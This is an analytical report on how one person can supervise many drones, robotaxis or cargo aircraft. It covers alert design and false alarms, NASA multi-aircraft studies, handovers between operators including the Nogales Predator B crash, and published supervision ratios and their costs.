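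Priority rules help when the queue is short enough for the order to matter. With 20 urgent cases, no order would be good enough. But suppose three drones need help, each case takes five minutes, and the drones can wait four, nine and 14 minutes. If the supervisor starts with the drone that has the least time left and ends with the one that has the most, all three get help before their deadlines. In the reverse order, the most urgent drone waits ten minutes and misses its deadline. The rule is easy to apply, but it needs reliable estimates of the time left, and a storm that drains batteries faster than expected makes those estimates wrong for the whole fleet.

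Ranking vehicles separately can also miss how they affect one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An aircraft broken down on the only landing pad may likewise need attention before one with a lower battery, because several others cannot land until the pad is clear.

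Supervisors often do better to make one decision for all the aircraft that share a problem. Waymo's new way of marking a blackout region works like this, as does the pause command that Wing's pilots use to stop launches. A single command saves a lot of time, but a mistake in it affects the whole group. Fleet-wide commands therefore need testing with the whole fleet, because sending one drone home is a poor test of what happens when 500 return together.

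Ten supervisors with 20 aircraft each rarely have serious trouble at the same moment by coincidence, so one or two spare people can cover the whole team. A common-cause event, such as a storm, removes that advantage. If all 200 aircraft need a five-minute decision started within ten minutes, each person can reach three, and the company needs 67 people. Paying 57 more people to be on standby would cancel the savings from having each supervisor oversee many aircraft. Calling them in from home would take too long for most of the aircraft.

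Spare people also have to be qualified and free to help. In Melbourne, the copilot was not approved to command a swarm, and the pilot had spent part of the afternoon doing the copilot's usual work. The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show. This is sensible, although two pilots still could not have sent hundreds of drones home one by one.

Limiting launches reduces how many aircraft can end up in the queue. A company can fly fewer aircraft when a storm is approaching and stop all launches as soon as it loses one for an unknown reason. In Tolleson, the second drone departed about seven minutes after the first collision, so an immediate halt would have saved it. The Melbourne operator now checks the wind with a single drone before a show, and the pilot can stop the launch at several set points. Each unnecessary halt means fewer deliveries, so managers may be tempted to wait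 for more evidence.

Stopping launches doesn't help aircraft that are already flying. If delivery drones leave at a steady rate on 20-minute trips, half of those in the air when launches stop will still be flying ten minutes later. In San Francisco, reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo acted sooner during a storm on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm and cut its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

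A company with aircraft in several cities can also spread each supervisor's aircraft across those cities. Suppose it has ten supervisors and 20 aircraft in each of ten cities, and a storm in one city leaves all 20 aircraft there needing help at once. If one supervisor oversees that whole city and each case takes five minutes, the last aircraft waits 95 minutes. If each supervisor instead oversees two aircraft in every city, each gets two cases, and no aircraft waits more than five minutes.

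Spreading a supervisor's aircraft across several cities adds work on ordinary days. Wing's pilots had to watch traffic and weather in only one area, whereas a supervisor with aircraft in ten cities has to follow conditions in all ten. The supervisor may therefore be able to oversee fewer aircraft on a quiet day, even though storms are easier to manage across the fleet.

Spreading the aircraft out does not help when the cause is not local. The Starlink failure was global, and a software fault can affect aircraft of the same model everywhere. To reduce these risks, a company can pay for a second, independent network and install each update on a few aircraft before the rest. But until the update reaches every aircraft, the supervisor has to oversee aircraft that look identical on the screen but may behave differently.

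## Alerts and displays that direct attention

A supervisor with 20 aircraft cannot watch each one closely, so which aircraft gets attention, and when, depends largely on alerts. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people lost far more time by not noticing problems than by solving them. Better alerts can help people notice problems sooner, but every alert interrupts what the supervisor is doing.

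### From sensor to action

When a light aircraft heads towards one of 20 cargo aircraft overseen by one supervisor, a sensor has to detect it before the system can alert the supervisor. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which the system could detect aircraft up to 15 nautical miles away if they broadcast their position, but had a radar range of eight. In a large fleet, several aircraft may detect the same intruder and each raise an alert. The fleet's own aircraft can also appear as traffic to one another.

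Software then predicts whether the two aircraft will come too close, and raises an alert if the prediction crosses a threshold. In NASA's system, a yellow alert came about 55 seconds before the predicted loss of safe separation, which left time to consult air traffic control. A red alert came 25 seconds before and meant the pilot should turn or change altitude immediately. Designers usually set thresholds low, because failing to warn of a collision is worse than prompting an unnecessary look at the screen. But a threshold that suits a supervisor of one aircraft produces 20 times as many alerts for a supervisor of 20.

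The software also has to rank alerts across the whole fleet, not just within each aircraft. It may have to compare a traffic conflict on one aircraft with a low battery on another, ideally by how long each can wait. The display then has to make clear which aircraft is in trouble, since the supervisor may be looking at a different one.

After noticing an alert, the supervisor needs to know the aircraft's altitude, its route and the controller's last instruction. Someone overseeing one aircraft probably knows these already, but someone overseeing 20 may have to look them up. The supervisor then has to select the right aircraft, send the command, and remember to put the aircraft back on course.

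### False alarms from twenty aircraft

Suppose each aircraft raises a false alert every two flight hours and a real one every 50. A supervisor overseeing one aircraft gets four false alerts in an eight-hour shift, which is tolerable. A supervisor overseeing 20 gets 80 false alerts in a shift, or ten an hour, and a real one every two and a half hours. In both cases, 25 of every 26 alerts are false, but the supervisor with 20 aircraft sees more alerts and so learns much sooner that most are false.

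If each false alert takes 30 seconds to check, ten false alerts an hour take up five minutes. A real alert then has about an 8 percent chance of arriving during a check, which delays the response by less than two seconds on average. Distrust could cause a longer delay, because a supervisor who gets used to finishing the current task before looking might lose ten seconds, or 40 percent of the time available after a red alert.

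For a supervisor of 20 aircraft to get only one false alert every two hours, each aircraft would have to average 40 flight hours between false alerts. Raising the alert threshold might achieve that, but alerts about real problems would then come later or not at all. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) separates two kinds of trust that this choice affects. False alarms weaken compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, while missed problems weaken reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert.

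False alerts are common in air traffic control. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that, in the US centres that handle cruising aircraft, 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false.

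It is less clear that controllers respond worse as a result. In laboratory experiments, most people ignored many alarms when no more than half were real, although this happened much less when they could check whether an alarm was valid. But *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 conflict alerts from actual operations, 47 percent of them false, and found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly or ignore more alerts.

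The controllers in that study often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they were already watching the traffic. A supervisor who looks at an aircraft only after an alert cannot do this, so the result is only weak reassurance about someone overseeing 20 aircraft.

### Traffic conflicts with one, three and five aircraft

NASA's simulation measured how well pilots responded to traffic alerts with different numbers of aircraft. Monk and colleagues analysed results from 15 active-duty drone pilots. Each pilot flew 40-minute trials with one, three and five simulated MQ-9 Reapers in busy airspace over northern California, and the order of the fleet sizes varied. The pilots also had to send the aircraft to circle over assigned areas, complete checklists, answer chat messages and occasionally search a video feed.

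Each trial included six planned traffic conflicts. The main display showed traffic alerts only for the one aircraft "in focus". For the others, pilots heard the alert and saw a banner on that aircraft's small panel, which they had to click before they could steer the aircraft. In the trials with three or five aircraft, two aircraft once had traffic conflicts at the same moment.

| Measure (averages, except separation losses) | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
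|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft in focus | 12.7 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Response to a single conflict, another aircraft | – | 14.3 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| Two conflicts at once, aircraft in focus | – | 17.2 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
| Two conflicts at once, the other aircraft | – | 30.5 seconds | 28.1 seconds |
| Losses of safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
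| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Circling beyond the assigned time | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |

The number of aircraft had little effect on how fast pilots responded to a single conflict. Two simultaneous conflicts slowed them greatly, because they usually dealt with the aircraft in focus first. They sent the other aircraft its first avoidance command after about 30 seconds, roughly when its yellow alert would have turned red. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until then.

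The second aircraft waited about 12 seconds longer for its command than the first, which suggests a limit that the experiment did not test. If each further aircraft added another 12 seconds, a fourth would get its command after about 53 seconds, two seconds before the predicted loss of separation. That would probably be too late, since an aircraft needs time to turn.

Pilots kept a safe distance in 99 percent of the conflicts. Only one of the three losses of safe distance came from a slow response, by a pilot overseeing five aircraft. The other two occurred because pilots returned to course too soon. But there were too few conflicts to show that overseeing five aircraft is as safe as overseeing one. Even zero losses in 86 conflicts would be compatible with a true loss rate of about 3 percent.

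*Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same experiment, reports that the researchers also excluded the worst performer, a sixteenth pilot whose slow responses and separation losses made the results an extreme outlier. Excluding that pilot is reasonable for estimating typical performance, but a company deciding how many aircraft to assign each supervisor also needs to know how its weakest supervisor would do.

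Alerts protected separation between aircraft, but performance fell most on tasks that had no alert. No alert sounded when a conflict was over, so pilots who had turned to another aircraft had to remember to send the first one back to its route. They also had to watch a timer to know when an aircraft had circled long enough, and with five aircraft to oversee, they let it circle more than three and a half minutes too long on average.

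The pilots' summed NASA-TLX ratings rose from 32 with one aircraft to 66 with three and 76 with five. They said about three was the most they could comfortably manage. They might have managed more with more automation, because in this experiment they had to direct each aircraft to every new area themselves.

### Maps, lists and sounds

A map shows where an aircraft is and what is near it, while a list makes it easier to find a particular aircraft or fault. Xu and colleagues found that pilots who tried FleetScape, the headset display with a miniature 3D map, followed positions and progress on the map and used a status list mainly to respond to alerts. When drones crowded together, pilots had trouble selecting a moving one on the map and had to use the list instead.

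Pilots lost awareness as the fleet grew, whichever view they used. On questions about the status of the drones, such as how many had stopped and why, they scored 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Their scores on the progress of the whole mission fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.70. Xu and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten drones, but most of the decline occurred between five and ten. The scores are imprecise because only six pilots took part, and the questions became harder as there were more drones to count.

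A supervisor looking at the map may miss a new line in the list, so many systems add a sound. But if every aircraft has the same tone, the supervisor can't tell from the tone which one is in trouble. NASA's pilots asked for more distinct sounds when two aircraft had conflicts. Sound may also work less well for cargo supervisors who are listening to controllers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, found that interruptions hurt trainees' awareness more when the interruptions used the same sense as the main task.

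Vibration could avoid that competition. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared visual alerts, vibration, and a combination of the two in an experiment with 18 people monitoring ground and air vehicles for hazards. Vibration alone and the combination both improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without adding workload, but people can feel well informed while missing something.

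Drawing attention sooner doesn't necessarily speed up the work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, tracked the eye movements of 32 students using a drone simulator. The students tended to look at instructions sooner when the instructions popped up as they were needed than when they stayed on the screen, but the students didn't finish the tasks any faster.

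### Switching focus and grouping alerts

NASA's pilots wanted the display to switch automatically to an aircraft when it raised an alert. Finding and selecting the aircraft by hand added two to three seconds. But an early version of FleetScape zoomed in on a selected drone, turned the map and followed the drone, which made pilots lose track of the others. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom.

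NASA's pilots wanted to reach the controls faster, and FleetScape's pilots objected to losing the overview. A display could satisfy both groups by opening the affected aircraft's controls beside a map that stays still. The controls should not open while the supervisor is halfway through a command, since a sudden switch could send that command to the wrong aircraft.

Grouping alerts is most useful when several have the same cause. If a storm closes a landing site for 12 drones, one message can list them all, whereas 12 separate messages might hide an unrelated motor fault. But grouping can also hide a drone that has only three minutes of battery left while the others have 15. Xu and colleagues recommend prioritizing drones with more than one problem, such as a low battery and a lost satellite position.

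### Explaining what the software did

When a drone changes course by itself, the supervisor needs to know why, but a full explanation takes time to read. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned their display after the students in their early test struggled with simultaneous events. They then showed 78 online workers recordings of about 90 seconds each. When two events happened at once, 64 percent of those who saw brief labels beside the drones understood both, compared with 48 percent of those who saw detailed explanations. Since the 78 people were divided among five recordings, the difference may be only two or three people.

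Simultaneous events also raised perceived workload. On a version of the NASA-TLX, median scores were 66 and 72.5 for the two recordings with one event, and 84.5 and 86 for two of the recordings with simultaneous events. A third recording with simultaneous events had a median of only 74, but it did not require viewers to look back and forth between the map and the video, so the layout may explain part of the difference.

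Explanations can also lead people to accept a drone's mistake. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began tracking it. Five of seven people with drone experience accepted that a person was there. Showing the camera image next to the explanation makes it easier to check, but only if the supervisor has time to look. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20 percent of the online workers said they had watched both video streams.

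### What a supervisor forgets while looking away

Each alert that draws a supervisor to one aircraft takes attention from the others. Chancey and Politowicz designed a NASA experiment called DRACO to measure how much people forget during such interruptions. Participants watch ten-minute recordings of two or four simulated air taxis. From time to time, they must stop for a memory test and judge whether a symbol is in the same position as the one three symbols earlier.

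The researchers vary the length and frequency of the interruptions, and include recordings without any. Three times per recording, they ask participants for details such as each aircraft's position, altitude and next sector. They predict that longer interruptions will make participants forget more, but less so if they understand the operation accurately. They also expect awareness to be worse with four aircraft than with two.

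By October 2024, eight of the 30 planned participants had taken part. The researchers planned to start submitting their findings in March 2025, but NASA does not appear to have published any results. They chose the number of participants to detect a 15 percent difference in awareness, so the experiment could easily miss a smaller one. Participants only watch, so the results would not show whether a supervisor who forgot something would then make a bad decision.

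### The case for and against showing only exceptions

An exception-only display hides or fades aircraft that are flying normally, which can save the supervisor a lot of time. If a supervisor checks each of 20 aircraft for two seconds every minute, the checks take 40 minutes of every hour. Suppose an exception-only display eliminates those checks but adds 20 seconds to each problem, because the supervisor first has to work out what is going on. With four problems an hour, the extra time adds up to only 80 seconds.

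Those 20 seconds hardly matter if a drone can wait ten minutes for a new landing site, but after a red traffic alert they leave five seconds to choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. Whether exception-only displays are safe therefore depends on how soon the aircraft needs a decision and how much the supervisor must know to make it. Wing's pilots needed to know little about individual drones because they only decided whether to pause launches, while someone rerouting a cargo plane has to know about the traffic, the weather and the controller's instructions.

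To keep some of the context without asking the supervisor to watch everything, designers can fade normal aircraft instead of removing them and show an aircraft's recent history alongside its alert. In a simulated wildfire-monitoring study that Jia describes in *Our paper was accepted by IJHCI*, people answered questions about the situation more accurately when they could look back at earlier information. Their accuracy fell when events came in clusters, which is also when a supervisor has the least time to look back. Earlier alerts also help, but they bring more false alarms.

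For the most urgent cases, the alternative is to let the software act. It can propose an action and wait for approval (*management by consent*) or act unless the person objects (*management by exception*). Monk and colleagues cite earlier research that favoured consent, and their pilots wanted the system to prepare a manoeuvre for them to approve. But a second aircraft could still wait 30 seconds for that approval. About 70 percent of the pilots said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat required immediate action.

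Rorie and colleagues suggest a compromise they call a working agreement. The pilot agrees in advance that if one aircraft already has an alert and a second comes into conflict, the software may steer the second one clear. The pilot still decides most manoeuvres, but the second aircraft doesn't have to wait for the pilot when two conflicts coincide.

An exception-only display also needs to show that it is still working. An empty screen could mean that all 20 aircraft are fine or that their data stopped arriving a minute ago. Showing the number of aircraft and the age of the latest data from each would let the supervisor tell the difference.

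## Handing aircraft from one operator to another

When an alert reveals a problem that will take a supervisor's full attention, the supervisor can pass an aircraft to a colleague. Companies also plan some handovers, for example at the end of a shift. In either case, the person taking over has to understand the state of an aircraft that someone else was watching, and both people have to know exactly when control changes.

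### From offer to confirmation

Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* presents suggestions collected for NASA's Ames Research Center in 2022 from six pilots, six air traffic controllers and a dispatcher. These 13 experts talked through 25 scenarios involving large cargo aircraft. The study included no flights or simulations, so their suggestions are informed opinion.

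Suppose a supervisor of five cargo aircraft wants to hand off one that has to detour around a storm. The supervisor first offers it to a colleague. The experts imagined software that estimates everyone's workload and lists colleagues who have time and already know the area. The chosen colleague could look at the flight before accepting it.

The receiver then needs a briefing on the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, its past and expected clearances, any faults, and the nearby traffic. Software could fill in most of this for the pilots to verify. Running notes could add details missing from the data, such as a controller's promise of a shorter route. Some experts also wanted the two pilots' shifts to overlap, but others objected that this would limit how many aircraft each person could oversee.

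The receiving station's settings must then match the aircraft's current settings. If the station is set to 8,000 feet and the aircraft is at 12,000, the aircraft might start descending as soon as the station takes control. The system also has to authenticate the receiver. According to Aptima, Chris Lyman of the US Army told NASA's working group that this means verifying that a person is allowed to control the aircraft and checking whether the system has been compromised.

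The riskiest step is the transfer of the control link, because both supervisors, or neither, may believe they are in charge. If the receiver takes control but the confirmation never reaches the first supervisor, both think the aircraft is theirs and may send conflicting commands. If the first supervisor clicks "release" and turns to another aircraft while the receiver is still waiting for the link to connect, each thinks the other has control.

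Sending more confirmations cannot guarantee that both supervisors agree on who has control, because the last message can always get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. A practical solution is to have the aircraft accept commands from only one station at a time and send that station's name to both screens. The first supervisor keeps watching the aircraft until the name changes, and the second supervisor confirms aloud. This establishes who has control, but that supervisor may still be looking at something else.

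If the receiver declines or doesn't answer, the current supervisor should keep control and the offer should go to someone else. But the current supervisor was already too busy, and if each unanswered offer takes 20 seconds to expire, three of them add a minute's delay. The aircraft therefore also needs a safe automatic response, such as holding or diverting.

For planned handovers, the experts recommended a quiet moment near the boundary of an air traffic sector, before the first radio call to the next controller. If a fault forces a handover, there may be no time to wait for a quiet moment.

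### The Nogales crash

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. The aircraft, with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US accident investigators to the border agency, explains that one lever had a different function on each console. On the pilot's console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stayed in the middle. Before moving control to the camera console, the pilot had to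 push its lever forward, or the engine would stop.

According to *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, which reproduces the investigators' report, the pilot's console failed to connect before take-off, so a technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. The accident pilot took over at 3 a.m. after a normal briefing, and the console froze soon afterwards.

The checklist required a pilot in each seat before switching control, and the agency's procedures allowed the technician to serve as the second pilot. But the agent left the room, and the pilot moved to the camera console alone. The pilot was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and left the lever in the middle, so switching control cut off the fuel.

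The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The console was not displaying engine data in its usual place, and the same tone sounded for every fault. Thinking this console had frozen too, the pilot and the technician shut off the ground transmitter. This was supposed to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a programmed route, but without an engine it kept descending until hills blocked the radio link. By the time the pilot's former instructor arrived from another building and noticed the misplaced controls, it was too late to regain contact. The investigators found that the second console had been working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

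Air traffic controllers also misunderstood the situation. The engine failure had shut down the aircraft's transponder, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA records that controllers lost its signal at about 3:33 and radar contact at about 3:39. A minute later, the pilot reported a lost link but did not mention that the aircraft had dropped below its protected airspace. Nobody declared an emergency. The controllers assumed the aircraft would fly home by itself, as others had done, and did not know where it was for nearly three hours.

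The investigators named two causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The agency had approved this pilot only on condition that an instructor was in the control station. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and had not completed the training modules on handovers. The consoles had already frozen nine times in three months, and in 2004 a Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a similar aircraft when switching positions but managed to restart it.

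The investigators issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency. They wanted the agency to have the manufacturer prevent accidental engine shutdowns, add clear alerts for engine failures and frozen consoles, and rank alerts by urgency. They also called for better emergency training and for a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, to be readily available. The recommendations to the FAA included keeping transponders powered at all times and having controllers and drone crews review emergency procedures together.

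After the crash, someone also proposed a design change that would block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. This would probably protect better than a checklist, because it still works when the pilot is in a hurry. The Nogales pilot was controlling only one aircraft and was not handing it to anyone else. A supervisor with four other aircraft would have had less time to find the mistake, and a colleague taking over would have known less about what had just happened.

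### Passing on the troubled aircraft or the healthy ones

The Nogales pilot had to transfer control of the aircraft because the console had failed. A supervisor whose station works can choose which aircraft to hand off. NASA's Langley Research Center prefers to hand off the one with the problem, so that one person can focus on it. Michael Politowicz told the working group that the decision also depends on how quickly someone can do the necessary tasks and whether they require sustained attention.

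The pilots in the Ames discussions mostly preferred to keep the faulty aircraft and hand over healthy ones, because they thought a newcomer would need too long to understand a developing problem. But they made an exception for busy airspace. A healthy aircraft approaching a major airport can take longer to explain than a faulty one in cruise, so it may be safer to keep the healthy aircraft and hand over the faulty one.

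Whether it is faster to hand over the troubled aircraft or the healthy ones also depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose it takes two minutes to hand over a troubled aircraft and 30 seconds to hand over a healthy one. A supervisor with three aircraft, one of them troubled, could hand over the healthy ones in one minute. With five aircraft this would take two minutes, the same as handing over the troubled one, and with ten it would take four and a half. These times may be optimistic, since handover tasks took Predator pilots about 24 minutes per aircraft.

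Langley's rule therefore works best with large fleets and problems that develop slowly. If a drone has to circle for 15 minutes while staff clear its landing site, the supervisor has time to brief a colleague, who can then watch it without distraction. Keeping the aircraft is better when a decision is due within a minute, as in a traffic conflict, because the briefing would use up that time. If the link to the aircraft has failed, neither choice restores control, but a colleague can still take over the phone calls.

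Handing over many healthy aircraft at once might save time but overwhelm the operator receiving them. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes two experiments in which 34 people monitored simulated drones while the size of the swarm changed. For small changes, the results were modest but consistent with the ideas that people cope better when the number of drones rises gradually and that their workload stays elevated for a while after the number falls. A supervisor who has just handed over several aircraft may therefore not be ready for a new problem right away.

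### The colleague who has to be free

Under Langley's rule, the receiver must either be free or first pass on other aircraft, which requires still more handovers. If the supervisor keeps the troubled aircraft, colleagues must have room for the healthy ones. In a team of m supervisors with N aircraft each, they end up with an average of:

aircraft per colleague = N + (N − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

The table applies this to a nominal ratio of 1:10 and compares it with paying one extra supervisor to stand by.

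| Supervisors with ten aircraft each | Aircraft per colleague after one supervisor passes on nine | Aircraft per person, counting one extra on standby |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 13 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 9.1 |

A company with two supervisors can rely on a 1:10 ratio only if each can temporarily oversee 19 aircraft when the other hands over nine to deal with a problem on the tenth, or if it pays a third person, which lowers the actual ratio to 1:6.7. A larger team can handle one troubled aircraft much more easily, but a second at the same time would require another free person, and the chance of this rises steeply with fleet size.

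Wolter and Davikoff report little support for dedicated standby pilots, because they would make poor use of staff and limit growth. Despite these cost concerns, someone still needs to take the aircraft, and after the Nogales accident, investigators wanted a backup readily available even for a single aircraft.

Planned handovers take staff time too. Under the arrangement assumed in the Ames discussions, different pilots would handle the ground, near-airport and cruise phases of each flight, so that each would know the local traffic and weather. A flight from one airport to another would then change hands four times: after taxiing out, after the climb, before the approach and after landing.

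With one supervisor for every five aircraft, an hour-long flight can use only 12 minutes of supervisors' time. If each handover occupies two people for two minutes, four handovers take 16 minutes of that time, more than the 12 available. If each lasts 30 seconds, the four take four minutes, a third of the 12. Keeping the same supervisor from take-off to landing avoids these handovers, but that supervisor may have to follow conditions in several places.

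### Does a second person reduce the work?

A colleague can also take over part of the work without taking over the aircraft. For example, one person could answer the radio while the other reroutes a flight. This avoids a full handover, but the two have to keep each other informed while they share the aircraft.

Suppose one supervisor is busy for 42 minutes of every hour, or 70 percent of the time. If a second person takes half the work, each has 21 minutes of it, plus perhaps five minutes of talking and checking. Each is much less busy than the one supervisor was, although their combined work has risen to 52 minutes. If the company uses the second person to expand the fleet instead, each can spend 37 minutes on aircraft before reaching 70 percent. Two people can then oversee about 1.8 times as many aircraft as one, so the number of aircraft per person falls.

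Coordination takes more effort when roles are unclear. According to Aptima, Andrew Hately of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol told the working group that adding a second operator had led to confusion in some operations because the roles were less defined. His account was an anecdote without figures, but it is plausible because both people may respond to the same alert, or each may leave it to the other.

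Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) wrote in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew* that the best way to divide the work was still unknown. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) addressed this question with a desktop simulation that examined the burden of coordinating several aircraft between several operators. Task load and crew size have to be studied together because a second person could help during a busy period but distract during a quiet one.

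Software can also share the work without any conversation, though someone has to check what it does. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, including NASA co-authors, asked ten experienced drone operators how they would divide a delivery mission between themselves and automation. The operators watched videos of six and twelve drones and rated each part of the mission from 0 (fully manual) to 100 (fully automated).

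| Part of the mission | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Planning before departure | 70 |
| Route planning | 69 |
| Departure and flight | 84 |
| Delivery | 66 |
| Return | 84 |

Operators who trusted automation more wanted it to handle more of the flying, delivery and return. The number of drones did not significantly affect operators' preferences or perceived workload, perhaps because six already seemed like a lot; one operator put the cutoff at four.

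These preferences are uncertain because the operators only watched videos, and the analysis treated each person's two ratings as coming from different people. The preference for automation was statistically significant for every part except delivery. Delivery included checking that the surroundings were safe for a drone to wait in the air, and some operators wanted a person to keep watching the video.

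## The ratios companies use and what they save

Companies want high supervision ratios because one salary then covers more flights. The ratios they publish are mostly limits that a regulator has approved or future targets, so they do not show how many aircraft a supervisor usually has in the air.

### Ceilings and plans

In July 2024, Australia began allowing each Wing pilot to oversee up to 50 drones in the air (Wing, 2024). Previously each pilot oversaw around 15, according to Drone News Africa's *Wing, DoorDash take drone delivery into Melbourne*. The United States already allowed Wing up to 50 drones per pilot, but under much tighter conditions. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) allowed these flights only by day, over restricted or sparsely populated areas, and with at least one person watching the sky.

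Zipline, which delivers medical supplies, food and retail goods, has different limits for different operations. In slides for a regional aviation meeting, Zipline (2026) lists a ratio of 1:100 among the approvals behind its home deliveries. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), valid until July 2027, allows the company up to ten aircraft per pilot. That waiver covers flights in areas closed to the public, with observers, a pilot on location and no paid cargo.

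Matternet, which makes delivery drones, first applied to fly three drones per pilot and two years later had a waiver for 20, as DroneDJ (2023) reported. But *Matternet granted FAA waiver for multiple drone operations* (Crider, 2023) noted that the waiver was valid only at the company's test site. When the parcel carrier UPS got permission in September 2023 to fly Matternet's drones from a remote centre, Matternet announced a ratio of up to three aircraft per pilot. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) records that UPS planned to start with one.

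Some figures are only goals. The Australian company Swoop Aero had approval for five drones per pilot in 2022 and planned to reach 30, according to Australian Aviation. NASA slides from 2019 gave 1:4 as the initial goal for small delivery drones and 4:400 as the long-term goal. The long-term goal averages 100 drones per person, but a team of four would share the fleet.

| Operation | Ratio | Date | Status | What the person does |
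|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, Australia | 1:50 | July 2024 | Approved ceiling | Watches the fleet, weather and traffic, and responds to alerts |
| Wing, US waiver | 1:50 | May 2023 to May 2025 | Approved ceiling | Checks routes and safety systems before flight, works with observers |
| Zipline, home delivery | 1:100 | May 2026 | Approval listed by the company | Watches the fleet and weather, can override a route |
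| Zipline, restricted areas | 1:10 | November 2025 to July 2027 | Approved ceiling | Surveys the site, works with observers |
| Matternet, test site | 1:20 | Early 2023 | Approved ceiling | Commands the drones through shared software |
| UPS, remote centre | 1:1, later 1:3 | September 2023 | Plan | Responds to traffic alerts, can hold, reverse or land a drone |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | 1:5, later 1:30 | May 2022 | Approved ceiling, then ambition | Oversees flights from a remote centre |
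| Wisk, air taxi | 1:3 | 2022 | Ambition, simulated in July 2026 | Checks flight plans, talks to controllers, can change a route |

None of these is an average of what supervisors oversee during a working day. Amazon does not appear to have published a ratio. DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026) counted 43 delivery hubs with FAA approval and 13 metropolitan areas in operation. An Amazon job advertisement describes a "flight monitor" who watches drone flights in real time.

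Companies use the higher ratios for jobs in which the supervisor rarely intervenes in an individual flight. *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* explains that Wing's pilots have neither a joystick nor a live camera feed, and that the drones plan their own routes. Pilots can still have a legal duty for each drone. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports that Zipline's 2023 exemption requires pilots to steer the drone well clear of crewed aircraft and other drones. A pilot with 100 drones could hardly do that without software that detects the conflict first.

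### The people on site

A higher ratio reduces the number of supervisors but not necessarily the total staff. Wing keeps ground staff in each service area for jobs such as repositioning a drone on its charging pad.

At UPS, moving the pilot off site initially increased the staff on one route from three people to four. The route had needed a pilot and two observers on location, but with the pilot in Kentucky, it needed three observers. UPS then planned to use ground radar instead of observers and keep about two ground crew for each pilot.

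Suppose UPS flies three such routes, each with one drone and two ground crew. At 1:1 it needs nine people, and at 1:3 it needs seven. Moving to 1:3 cuts pilots by two thirds but total staff by only 22 percent, much as sharing pilots among Predators did. To save more, UPS would have to let one ground crew handle more drones, or have the customer's employees load them.

### Cost per aircraft hour

If a supervisor costs C dollars an hour and oversees N aircraft, the arithmetic is:

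supervision cost per aircraft hour = C ÷ N

The table uses C = $100 and assumed flight times of 20 minutes for a parcel delivery and 30 minutes for a full four-seat air taxi.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Per aircraft hour | Per parcel | Per taxi seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $33.33 | $12.50 |
| 3 | $33 | $11.11 | $4.17 |
| 6 | $17 | $5.56 | $2.08 |
| 20 | $5 | $1.67 | $0.63 |
| 50 | $2 | $0.67 | – |
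| 100 | $1 | $0.33 | – |

Most of the saving comes from the first few aircraft added per supervisor. Going from one aircraft to three saves $67 per aircraft hour, which is 70 percent of what the company would save by going from one to 20. Going from 20 to 100 saves another $4.

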